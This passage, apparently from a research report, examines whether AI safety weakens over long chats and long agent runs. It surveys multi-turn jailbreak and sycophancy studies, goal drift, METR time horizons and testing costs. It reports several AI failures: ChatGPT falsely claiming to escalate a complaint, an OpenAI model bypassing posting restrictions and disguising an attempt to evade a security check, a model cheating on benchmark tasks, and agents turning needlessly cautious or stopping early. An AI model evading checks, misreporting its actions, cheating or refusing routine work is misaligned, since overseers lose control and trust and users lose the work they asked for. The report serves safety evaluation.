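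A large overall increase may also come from a single weakness. *APort Vault* (2026) tests whether attackers can persuade AI agents that handle payments to make forbidden transfers. In one category of attack, successes rose from 1 in 2,184 attempts with a single turn to 112 in 2,183 with several turns. The other five categories changed little, with a combined 9 successes with a single turn and 18 with several. The success rate across all six categories is about 14 times higher with several turns, but only about twice as high if that one category is left out. A breakdown by turn wouldn't show that nearly all the added risk came from one type of attack.

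### What neutral text does

If length alone weakens safety training, irrelevant text should weaken it too. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks for models that could use tools. With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but the results section reports only that it halved. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high throughout.

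The amount of text can greatly affect a model's behavior, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Refusals are also a misleading measure here, because at 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks. A model that stops refusing is not obviously more dangerous if it can no longer complete tasks. Random tokens are also unlike anything in a real chat, and GPT-4.1-nano coped better with ordinary prose than with random tokens.

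In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small open models 999 yes-or-no factual questions, either immediately or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. When the earlier turns were only procedural confirmations, the ratio of right to wrong answers improved for all three models as the conversation grew. When the earlier turns nudged the model toward the wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate with length and less likely to say it didn't know. The other two models did not lose accuracy with length, and they said "I don't know" more often.

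This test measures factual accuracy, and a model might stay accurate while its safety training weakens. But it shows that a misleading conversation can do harm that a neutral one of the same length doesn't. The experiment with "Acknowledged" placeholders in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* also suggests this, because the length of earlier replies hardly mattered.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversation histories, so their study is especially relevant to everyday use. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot whatever they would normally ask one. They sent an average of 90 queries, and the conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then gave each history to five models, followed by requests for personal advice adapted from Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply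 counted as sycophantic, or overly agreeable, if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

As a control, the researchers also used unrelated conversations of the same length. These raised the rate of agreeable replies by 15 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while real histories raised it by 25 and 12 points. For these two models, then, over half of the effect of a real history could have come from any long text in the input. This is fairly good evidence that length is a cause, although the researchers had to exclude more than half of the unrelated conversations for Llama 4 Scout because it produced gibberish.

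Other results from the same study suggest that content matters more than length. The researchers also condensed each history into a short profile of the user, much as a chatbot's memory feature does, and told the model to personalize its advice. With the profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose by 45 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 33, compared with 12 and 2 for the full history, which ran to tens of thousands of tokens. GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly with either.

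Reporting by session length can mislead when a chatbot has memory. A user might get the most flattering advice in the first reply of a new chat, where a breakdown by turn would make the risk look lowest.

### Earlier concessions and a user who pushes

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of earlier concessions by keeping the final request the same and changing what came before it. They found that the earlier conversation affected whether a model complied. The models they tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, are now old. The result supports the idea that a model's own replies can make it more likely to comply with unsafe requests, but it can't show how often this happens with ordinary users, because the researchers constructed the conversations to look for the effect.

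Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested two kinds of user pressure on DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. They had GPT-5.2 generate 50 profiles of patients seeking mental health support and then play those patients in conversations of up to 20 rounds. In one version, the patient followed a planned path from everyday worries to more difficult demands, whatever the tested model replied. In the other, the patient adapted to each reply.

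The two versions led to failures almost equally often, in 87.3% and 88% of conversations. But the average failure came at round 9.21 with the planned patient and at round 4.64 with the adaptive one. The same models failed about twice as early because the user behaved differently, so a turn number means little without a description of the user. A developer could move many of its failures from the "turn 10" row of a table to the "turn 5" row by changing only the simulated user. Anyone publishing such a table would have to describe the simulated user in detail and use the same one for every model.

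These failure rates are high partly because the standard was strict. About half of the failures were excessive reassurance, such as promising an anxious patient that nothing bad would happen. GPT-5.2 also served as the judge. The planned conversations put the hardest demands in later rounds, which made late failures more likely.

The same doubt applies to *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese about medical ethics. Two judge models scored each reply from 1, the most harmful, to 10. The median score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. But in the example the researchers describe as representative, the first question is harmless and the last is plainly harmful. A model could score lower on the third question even if it had never seen the first two.

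Asking the third question on its own would separate the two effects. If its median score were still 5.5, the earlier turns would probably have contributed little to the fall. If the score were 8, the earlier turns would account for a good part of it.

In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a small study from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Liu, Zheng and colleagues varied the instructions a chatbot received during 27 conversations of 12 turns each. Nine simulated people each talked to the chatbot under three conditions: periodic prompts to keep it grounded, a single safety instruction, and neither. Judge models scored how far the chatbot had confirmed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4.

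Periodic grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). The researchers detected no difference between periodic grounding and the single instruction. If the chatbot had been drifting steadily, repeated reminders should have worked better than a single one, but nine simulated people are too few to rule out steady drift. Despite its title, the pilot does not measure degradation over time, because each conversation received one score for all 12 turns.

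### Fifteen closed models under repeated attack

For commercial models, the broadest evidence comes from Conley and Chang at Cisco. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The attacker's success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% on single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. Seven of the 15 show how differently the two tests rank the models:

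| Model | Attack success, single prompts | Attack success, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would prefer Gemini 3 Pro to Nova 2 Lite, but the second column is strong evidence for the opposite choice. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, roughly halved the attacker's success rate over several turns. A disclosure that gave results by session length but didn't mention this setting would omit important information.

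Repeated attempts could explain most of the rise from 2.19% to 11.16% that Conley and Chang found for Claude Opus 4.5, even if the model does not weaken over a conversation. If each multi-turn attack gave the attacker five independent tries at a 2.19% chance, the success rate would be 10.5%. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives 13.0%, about half of the actual 24.68%, so that model would need a further explanation. Its attackers might have had more tries or made better use of the replies.

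For the three Amazon models, the attack success rate was 26 to 35 percentage points lower in the multi-turn test than with single prompts. More chances can't make an attacker less successful, and it would be odd if longer conversations made a model that much safer. More likely, the single prompts included kinds of attack that worked especially well on these models and that the multi-turn test used less. If the two tests differ in content as well as length, we can't use the gap between them to measure the effect of length for any of the 15 models.

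Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results. In its summary of the study, Cisco argues that protection has to move outside the model, and names its own product, AI Defense, as one that can use the findings. The researchers chose to include prompts with high success rates, and they tested models without the filters that a finished product might add. The 88.30% figure is therefore a score on Cisco's test, not the chance that a real attacker succeeds against a finished product, though none of this makes the numbers wrong.

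In an earlier study of eight open models, Cisco found that multi-turn attacks succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-turn ones. Such increases are therefore common among both open and closed models, though not universal, as the Amazon results show.

### The Brooks transcripts

Experiments with simulated users rarely come close to the length of the conversations that worry the public. The transcripts of Allan Brooks's month with ChatGPT, which Adler read with Brooks's permission, are longer than the seven *Harry Potter* books combined. ChatGPT told Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence that he couldn't die.

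Near the end of the episode, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate Brooks's complaint. When he doubted this, it replied that it had also raised an alert manually. A few hours later, it described the conversation as a serious incident marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to do this. Each false claim built on the one before, as one would expect if earlier replies serve as examples for later ones.

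But a model that describes its own abilities inaccurately might also make such a claim in the first reply of a new chat. The transcripts can't settle this because they contain only the conversation that took place. A researcher could remove ChatGPT's earlier false claims, ask the same final questions and see whether the model still gave false answers.

The case also can't establish how often month-long conversations go wrong, whether one in ten or one in a hundred thousand. It became public because it went badly, and reporters don't cover the ones that go well. OpenAI is much better placed to estimate the rate. The case does prove that a widely used product could behave this way over a very long period, and that a ten-turn test is a poor imitation of what some people do.

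### Evidence that behavior settles or that training can help

A decline can level off. Dongre and colleagues found that drift from a goal settled at a roughly stable level, and their second experiment supports this. They asked models to write three bullet points in a formal tone, then gave instructions that increasingly conflicted with this over eight turns. The models' departures from the reference model fluctuated within a range and did not keep growing. However, eight turns is a short conversation, and findings about keeping a formal tone may not apply to refusing to help with a weapon.

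In their main experiment, the models they measured played customers in simulated conversations with a shopping or airline assistant, so the drift was in the simulated user. If simulated users lose track of their goals, a long safety test may become easier as it goes on without the tester noticing. This may partly explain why the user's messages in Salmani and Lewis's test became milder. A tester who reports results by depth should check that the simulated user is still asking for the same thing at turn 100.

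Researchers study when conversations fail using survival analysis, a method from medicine that estimates how long patients last before something goes wrong. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies it to models that give inconsistent answers under pressure. The risk varied from turn to turn. Failure tended to follow abrupt changes in the conversation, while gradual changes of topic were a sign of resilience. A simple statistical model could flag most failing conversations several turns in advance. Such warnings are useful for product safeguards, but a varying risk does not necessarily rise as conversations lengthen, and inconsistent answers are often harmless.

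Training can also make safety last longer. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) follows small open models, with roughly 3 and 7 billion parameters, through ten-turn conversations and records when a reply first falls below a safety threshold. On some test sets, more than half of the conversations with the original models failed before the end. After training for multi-turn safety, the models failed later or not at all. A sharp decline in one model's safety over a conversation is therefore weak evidence about its successor, particularly if the developer has seen the decline and trained against it.

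### How far the results apply to frontier models

The steepest measured declines come from small models, and larger commercial ones have often done better. In the Japanese medical test, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 9 on all three turns, and GPT-5 stayed between 8 and 9. Some models specialized for medicine ended below 4. Two of the specialized models also scored lower overall than the general models of the same size they were built from, so size doesn't explain the whole difference. A hospital can't assume that a specialized model is as safe as the original general model.

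GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also held steady in two experiments with long inputs, one on refusals and one on flattery. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the refusal experiment used meaningless text as padding and the flattery experiment used only ten advice scenarios. Neither experiment tested pressure from a persistent user, under which GPT-5.4 did much worse than its single-prompt score suggested.

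Cisco's results for the frontier models of early 2026 show that a low failure rate on single prompts does not guarantee a low one over several turns, but they do not show that any of those models became more likely to fail with each successive reply. OpenAI's 2025 statement that its safeguards can degrade is still the most direct claim by a frontier developer that this happens, but it included no figures. The large gap between Anthropic's single-turn and multi-turn scores on self-harm is consistent with all four explanations.

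None of the controlled experiments covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. Their developers could test both models by making the same request after 1, 50 and 200 turns of ordinary conversation, and then after equally long conversations in which the model had already made a concession.

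## Whether agents misbehave more on longer tasks

A long task gives an agent more chances to do something it shouldn't, and OpenAI has described serious misbehavior by a model it built for very long tasks. There is much less evidence that an agent becomes more likely to misbehave with each step it takes. In one set of experiments, most recent models kept to their assigned goal for 30 steps, but several strayed from it after taking over a run in which a weaker model had already gone wrong. Obstacles and earlier bad behavior in a run seem to predict misbehavior better than the length of the run does.

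### How an agent run differs from a chat

In a chat, the user reads each reply and can object before going on. An agent may take 300 steps between the request and its final report, and the user may never look at them. The pressure on an agent to misbehave usually comes from the task rather than a person, for example when a command fails or a system denies access. The result of each step goes back into the model's input, so by step 200 the model is working mostly from its own earlier commands and their output.

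An agent's steps also have direct effects. An agent with the right permissions can delete a database, while a chatbot's bad advice about one can cause damage only if someone follows it.

A series of reasonable steps can cause harm. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one that nobody has opened for a year, confirms that it has permission to delete the folder, and does so. Each command is normal for the job, but the folder held the only copy of the company's old contracts. A grader who looked at each step separately might pass all of them.

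Results by depth are harder to produce for agents than for chat because graders can disagree about when a run went wrong. Suppose an agent deletes a folder after taking a year of disuse as proof that nobody needed it. One grader might place the failure at the deletion and another at the earlier assumption, so the same failure could go in different rows of a table. A tester could avoid some of these disagreements by recording the first action that the user can't undo, but that rule would miss an agent that reads private files and changes nothing.

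### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI paused an internal model, the one that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, after monitored use exposed unexpected failures. OpenAI describes two main incidents in its July 20, 2026 account.

In the first case, the model was working on a public benchmark. Its instructions were to post results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and bypassed the restrictions meant to keep it from posting outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

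In the second incident, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A security check stopped it, so it disguised its next attempt. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to avoid the check.

OpenAI restored limited access after making the changes described earlier. It reports that training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer. The new monitor can pause a run and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations, it judged all the actions that the monitor missed to be minor. In one of them, the model's commands had frozen, and it tried to stop every process it was allowed to on that machine, but the command timed out.

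The account partly supports longer tests. In the first incident, the model needed about an hour to find a way past the restrictions, so a 30-minute test would have recorded no misbehavior. But the restrictions mattered as much as the time, because a ten-hour run without them might also have shown no misbehavior. Earlier models faced the same restrictions and gave up on the public submission, so a longer test would probably have changed little for them.

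OpenAI doesn't give a failure rate for any duration. It reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it doesn't say how many runs that covers. If a tester sees no failures in n independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 1% for 300 runs and 0.01% for 30,000.

So the account supports both staged release, which exposed the failures, and long tests, which OpenAI could build once it knew what to look for. It supports publishing results by duration less directly. OpenAI's monitor covers whole runs, so the company could count the serious alarms in the first hour of work, the next nine hours and all later hours, then divide each count by the hours its agents worked in that period. This would give it an alarm rate for each period from the limited release it already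 relies on.

### Goal drift over 30 steps

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its instructions as a run goes on. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) measured it over inputs of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tested tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and something in the environment pushed against the goal. Because length and pressure occurred together, this result doesn't show the effect of length alone.

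Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran newer models through the same simulation, in which an agent manages a stock portfolio quarter by quarter. The system prompt tells the agent to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders press it to reduce emissions instead. Each stock serves one goal at the expense of the other. Let S be the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and T the total budget. The drift at a given step is

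0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T

If the agent has invested the whole budget, the score is M/T, the share of the money in the wrong stocks. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 means the agent has completely abandoned the goal.

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the study, drifted from its goal. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed at zero drift for 30 steps apart from small fluctuations. If more steps were enough to cause drift, some of these models should have started to drift too. However, 30 steps is few compared with the hundreds in a real programming job.

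The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted at all on their own, generally moved further from the goal. Versions that reason before acting did better, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often seemed to identify the correct goal and still failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

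This resembles chats in which a model's earlier concessions make later ones more likely. It matters because a developer may use a cheap model for the start of a job and pass the difficult part to a better one. A test that starts the better model with a clean history would miss the problem.

### Twice as many steps

Menon and colleagues varied the length of the history directly in one experiment. The agent first had to pursue lower emissions for 16 or 32 steps, as a means to an end, and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and the next ten steps, and then a newer model took over for another ten. After the 16-step phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift. After the 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did, and drift scores were higher for most of the other models.

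Part of that apparent effect of length may be arithmetic. The models that failed usually put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. Suppose each quarter brings the same sum, and GPT-4o-mini spent all of it on low-emission stocks. If the new model then makes ten quarters of right purchases, its drift score depends on how many wrong ones it inherited, even though its behavior is the same. With the 16-step phase, it inherits 26 quarters of wrong purchases and scores 26/36, or 72%. With the 32-step phase, it inherits 42 and scores 42/52, or 81%.

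The number of old stocks can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped getting back to zero, since that depends on whether it sells them. But each experiment had only ten runs, and the results varied a lot between them. The fairest reading is that a longer bad history can do more damage than a shorter one. The experiment doesn't compare good histories of different lengths.

Another test more closely resembles a model forgetting its instructions. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make lower emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on, switched at once. The models that didn't switch still had the new instruction in their input, but their own 15 previous steps seem to have influenced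 them more.

Few developers would deliberately change a goal this way. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* tells them to put changed instructions in the newest turn, because a request that alters earlier parts of a conversation can return an error.

Some apparent drift also comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini held perfectly to its goal only when the system prompt spelled out that the budget included stocks it already owned. Drift isn't always bad behavior, either. In a second simulation, set in an emergency room, Menon and colleagues assigned the goal of putting insured patients first and scored a model as drifting if it put the sickest first instead. Many people would prefer the model that drifted. A developer that publishes drift by number of steps would therefore also need to publish the exact wording of the goal, or readers couldn't tell whether a high score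 was alarming.

### Agents that become too cautious

Long runs can also make an agent less willing to act. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 and its *Prompting best practices* both list "caution that builds up" among the ways the model differs from earlier ones. Affected agents ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work.

One plausible cause is the notes that many agents keep. An agent that once overwrote the wrong file may add a note to ask before editing anything, and a week later that note is still there, along with a dozen like it. Anthropic suggests removing some lines from agents' notes and rules. If notes are the cause, the caution may carry over into new sessions, so an agent's behavior could be as bad in the first ten minutes of a session as in the tenth hour.

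Fable 5.2 also sometimes stops too early on long tasks and lists what remains or offers to continue. An ordinary obstacle such as a timeout can make it stop. It stops early more often when the developer has set it to think less. OpenAI's long-running model, by contrast, kept going at obstacles where it should have stopped.

Needless caution wastes the user's time, and it can weaken oversight. Someone who has approved 40 harmless requests in an afternoon is unlikely to read the forty-first carefully. OpenAI had a similar concern about its monitor. The first version was deliberately conservative, and the company has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

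Early stopping can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose two agents each have a 0.1% chance of a serious unwanted action at every step. One usually gives up after 50 steps and the other finishes the job in 500. About 5% of the first agent's runs will include such an action, compared with 39% of the second's, although they are equally safe per step.

Results by depth would correct for this but could introduce another error. Suppose half of an agent's runs are cautious, with a 0.1% risk per step, and end by step 100. The other half are bold, with a 1% risk per step, and keep going. The average risk rises from 0.55% per step at the start to 1% after step 100 because only the bold runs are left. The agent appears to get worse, even though no individual run has become riskier. This is the reverse of the earlier chat example, where risky conversations dropped out and the model appeared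 to improve. A developer could check for this by reporting the long runs separately, including how they behaved in their first 100 steps.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known figure about AI and long tasks has little to do with any of these failures. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time and H is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

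chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. With b = 1 and a horizon of 40 hours, the model would complete 80% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), crediting The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

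The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In METR's January version of the test, 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. Human times in the new version are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every change of assumptions tested. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between one person and another, would move the horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be 17 hours or 92.

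METR states that the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might need only one working day for a task that takes a person 40 hours. And a failure in METR's test usually means that the agent didn't solve the problem, which is harmless.

Repetition also matters more for measuring safety than for measuring ability. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because they could be split among a thousand people. But a single agent that solves them all has a thousand chances to do something unwanted. If the risk were 0.1% per problem, the agent would have a 63% chance of doing something unwanted at least once, even if every problem were easy.

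### Cheating and the time horizon

METR does record one kind of misbehavior in its tests: cheating, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. METR looks for this with automatic checks and human reviewers. In June 2026, METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three figures for it: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 if the runs with cheating are left out, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of them robust.

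Cheating, which is a nuisance when measuring capability, could be the main result in a safety disclosure. METR already knows how long each task takes a human and which runs its reviewers flagged, so it could publish the share of runs with cheating for tasks that take under one hour, one to eight hours, and more than eight hours. Six runs on each of the 31 longest tasks in the January version would give 186 runs, enough to reveal a large difference, though repeated runs on one task are not independent evidence.

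If cheating turned out to be more common on longer tasks, the first explanation to check would be that those tasks are harder, which could produce the pattern even if length itself had no effect. An honest attempt usually earns credit on an easy task, but cheating may be the only way to earn credit on a task the model can't solve, and training on such tasks can reward cheating.

### Duration, number of actions or difficulty

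Clock time is the weakest of the three measures. METR doesn't publish how long agents take because the figure depends so much on which company runs the model and what software surrounds it. If a developer moved its agent to faster chips, a ten-hour job could take five hours, and a failure reported at hour eight would instead be reported at hour four, with no change in behavior. Hours are still useful for planning supervision.

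The number of actions is a better measure of length because each action is a chance to do harm. But many actions don't always lead to harm, and most recent models completed 30 steps of the trading simulation without misbehaving. Actions also aren't equally risky. Reading 500 files is probably safer than making five changes to a live payment system. Counting only the actions that change something outside the agent's own workspace would be more useful.

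A task's difficulty predicts whether an agent will finish it, but difficulty is hard to measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Above that range, longer tasks were steadily harder. Difficulty also varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Since the time a task takes people only loosely predicts whether AI will succeed at it, it's unlikely to predict misconduct precisely.

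The number of barriers an agent meets may predict serious misbehavior better than any of these factors. Both of OpenAI's main incidents involved a barrier. If a task had three barriers, and each independently carried the 19% risk from OpenAI's barrier test of Astra, the chance of at least one attempt to get around them would be 47%. Long and difficult tasks probably contain more barriers, so length and difficulty could appear to cause failures that the barriers caused.

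A fairly simple experiment could separate these possibilities. A tester would put the same barrier at step 20 of some runs and step 200 of others, on both easy and hard tasks, and have some agents wait an hour before reaching it. If agents tried to get around the barrier more often at step 200, all else equal, then being further into a run would itself be a risk. If they did so only on hard tasks, it would be better to report behavior by difficulty. The tester would also need runs with a small, unnoticed violation in the first 180 steps, because Menon and colleagues' results suggest that such a violation could matter more than the number of steps.

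## What measurement by session length would cost

Generating the tested model's side of 384 conversations, each with 100 exchanges, would cost only about $1,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's list prices if the developer avoids paying full price every time the model rereads the conversation. Expert time would cost far more. Simulated users and automatic judges can also become less reliable in long sessions, which more spending won't easily fix, and a tester might mistake their errors for a change in the model.

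### How many conversations a tester needs

Anthropic's 60% score on self-harm conversations came with a margin of ±14 points. If that is the usual 95% margin and the conversations are independent, the sample size follows from

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of conversations that passed and n is the number of conversations. With p at 0.6 and a margin of 0.14, n is about 47. The 94% (±7) score on claude.ai implies about 44, so the two tests were probably of similar size.

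A sample of 47 conversations was enough to show that the system prompt made a large difference. Splitting that sample among five session lengths would leave only nine or ten conversations for each, with a margin of error of about ±30 percentage points.

| Share that passed | Conversations | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | ±30 points |
| 60% | 47 | ±14 points |
| 90% | 100 | ±6 points |
| 90% | 384 | ±3 points |

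Comparing two depths takes more conversations than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, a tester needs about 200 independent conversations at each depth. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes nearly 700 at each depth. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library for this kind of calculation.

The formula also gives margins that are too narrow for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests for which they knew the true score. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when every conversation passes, because it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 72% to 100% for ten passes out of ten. Tables by depth will contain many groups this small.

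A tester can use the same conversations to measure behavior at each depth, since a conversation that lasts 100 exchanges also passes through the tenth, the twentieth and so on. Running separate conversations for each of those ten depths would take 5.5 times as many exchanges. Using the same conversations also makes early and late results easier to compare, because a difficult scenario is likely to lower both.

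### Why thousands of grades may be worth only dozens

Grading every reply in 47 conversations of 100 exchanges produces 4,700 grades, but the tester can't simply put 4,700 into the formula. Replies in the same conversation share a user, a topic and a history, so one bad reply may make the next more likely.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error when grades within a group tend to agree. The 4,700 grades contain no more information than 47 would if all the grades within each conversation agree, and they count as 4,700 independent grades if they are unrelated. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered margin was about three times the simple one, so the questions provided only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

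Conversations from the same scenario can be correlated too. Anthropic's influence operations test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Suppose a model always fails in four of the scenarios and always passes in the other 12. Its score is 75%, with a margin of error of ±7 points if all 160 conversations are treated as independent, but ±21 points if each scenario is treated as a single observation. Bowyer and colleagues found that even intervals that account for this clustering are unreliable in small samples, where they prefer Bayesian methods.

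Repeating each scenario soon stops helping much. In one of Miller's examples, with pass-or-fail questions of evenly spread difficulty, running each question K times multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Ten runs cut the variance by 60%, and no number of runs can cut it by more than 67%. After ten conversations per scenario, the tester would gain much more from new scenarios than from further repeats. This supports those who would rather spend money on better scenarios, but it is compatible with reporting by length, because the tester can run the new scenarios for 100 exchanges and grade every reply.

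### The price of rereading

A chat model has to process the whole conversation again for each reply, so the cost grows much faster than the conversation. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, a conversation of n exchanges requires

500 × n × (n + 1) / 2

input tokens. That comes to 27,500 tokens for 10 exchanges and 2,525,000 for 100.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. With caching, where the provider stores text the model has already processed, rereading that text costs $0.20 per million tokens. The illustrative table below assumes that the model writes 400 of the 500 tokens in each exchange.

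| Cost of the tested model | 10 exchanges | 100 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Input for one conversation, no caching | $0.22 | $20.20 |
| Input for 384 conversations, no caching | $84 | $7,757 |
| Input for 384 conversations, with caching | $17 | $344 |
| Output for 384 conversations | $61 | $614 |

Caching removes about 96% of the input cost of the longer conversations. The table leaves out any extra charge for storing text. It also leaves out the tokens a model uses to reason before answering, which could multiply the output cost. Long tests have become cheaper recently. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut the price of rereading by 75% when it released Fable 5.1 in September.

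The simulated user and the judge also have to read the conversation. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, divides its costs into the same three parts. It uses 1,875 conversations per model, each four to five minutes long, for a total of 125 to 156 hours.

If the user and judge models each cost as much as the tested model, 384 long conversations would cost about $2,900 with caching. Testing ten risk areas, each with and without the product's system prompt, would cost about $57,000 with caching and about $500,000 without it. A large developer could easily afford the lower amount but might reasonably question spending $500,000.

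### Expert time

A conversation of 100 exchanges at 500 tokens each contains roughly 37,500 words, which takes two and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all 384 conversations would take 960 hours, or about 24 full-time weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, the reading would cost $96,000 for one risk area, more than 30 times the computing cost with caching.

Instead of reading every transcript in full, a reviewer could read the passage around each suspected failure, plus a random sample of complete transcripts to look for failures that the judge missed. Reading forty complete transcripts would take 100 hours. *SaFeR-Steer* relied on a sample in this way, with three people annotating each of 200 dialogues. The automatic judge agreed with the human pass-or-fail decisions 89% of the time, compared with 91% agreement among the people. Those dialogues had at most ten turns, so the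 result is weak evidence of how well an automatic judge would assess the hundredth turn.

Experts also have to write the scenarios, and a simulated user who talks for 100 exchanges may need a more detailed specification than one who stops after ten. Expert material can be extremely expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a dataset of 510 annotated contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. Most safety scenarios would cost far less, but the expense of expert work helps explain why many specialized tests are small.

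### Long agent runs

Agent runs use far more tokens than chats. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) measured agents that converted neuroscience data for reuse. With the study's longer instructions, the median run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took 12 million tokens, 180 steps and 56 minutes. The median run in OpenAI's Codex took 25 million tokens, 340 steps and 62 minutes. At Fable 5.2's input prices, 12 million tokens would cost $2.40 if nearly all of them were cached rereads and $96 if none were. At those rates, 384 runs would cost about $900 to $37,000.

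Published bills vary just as widely:

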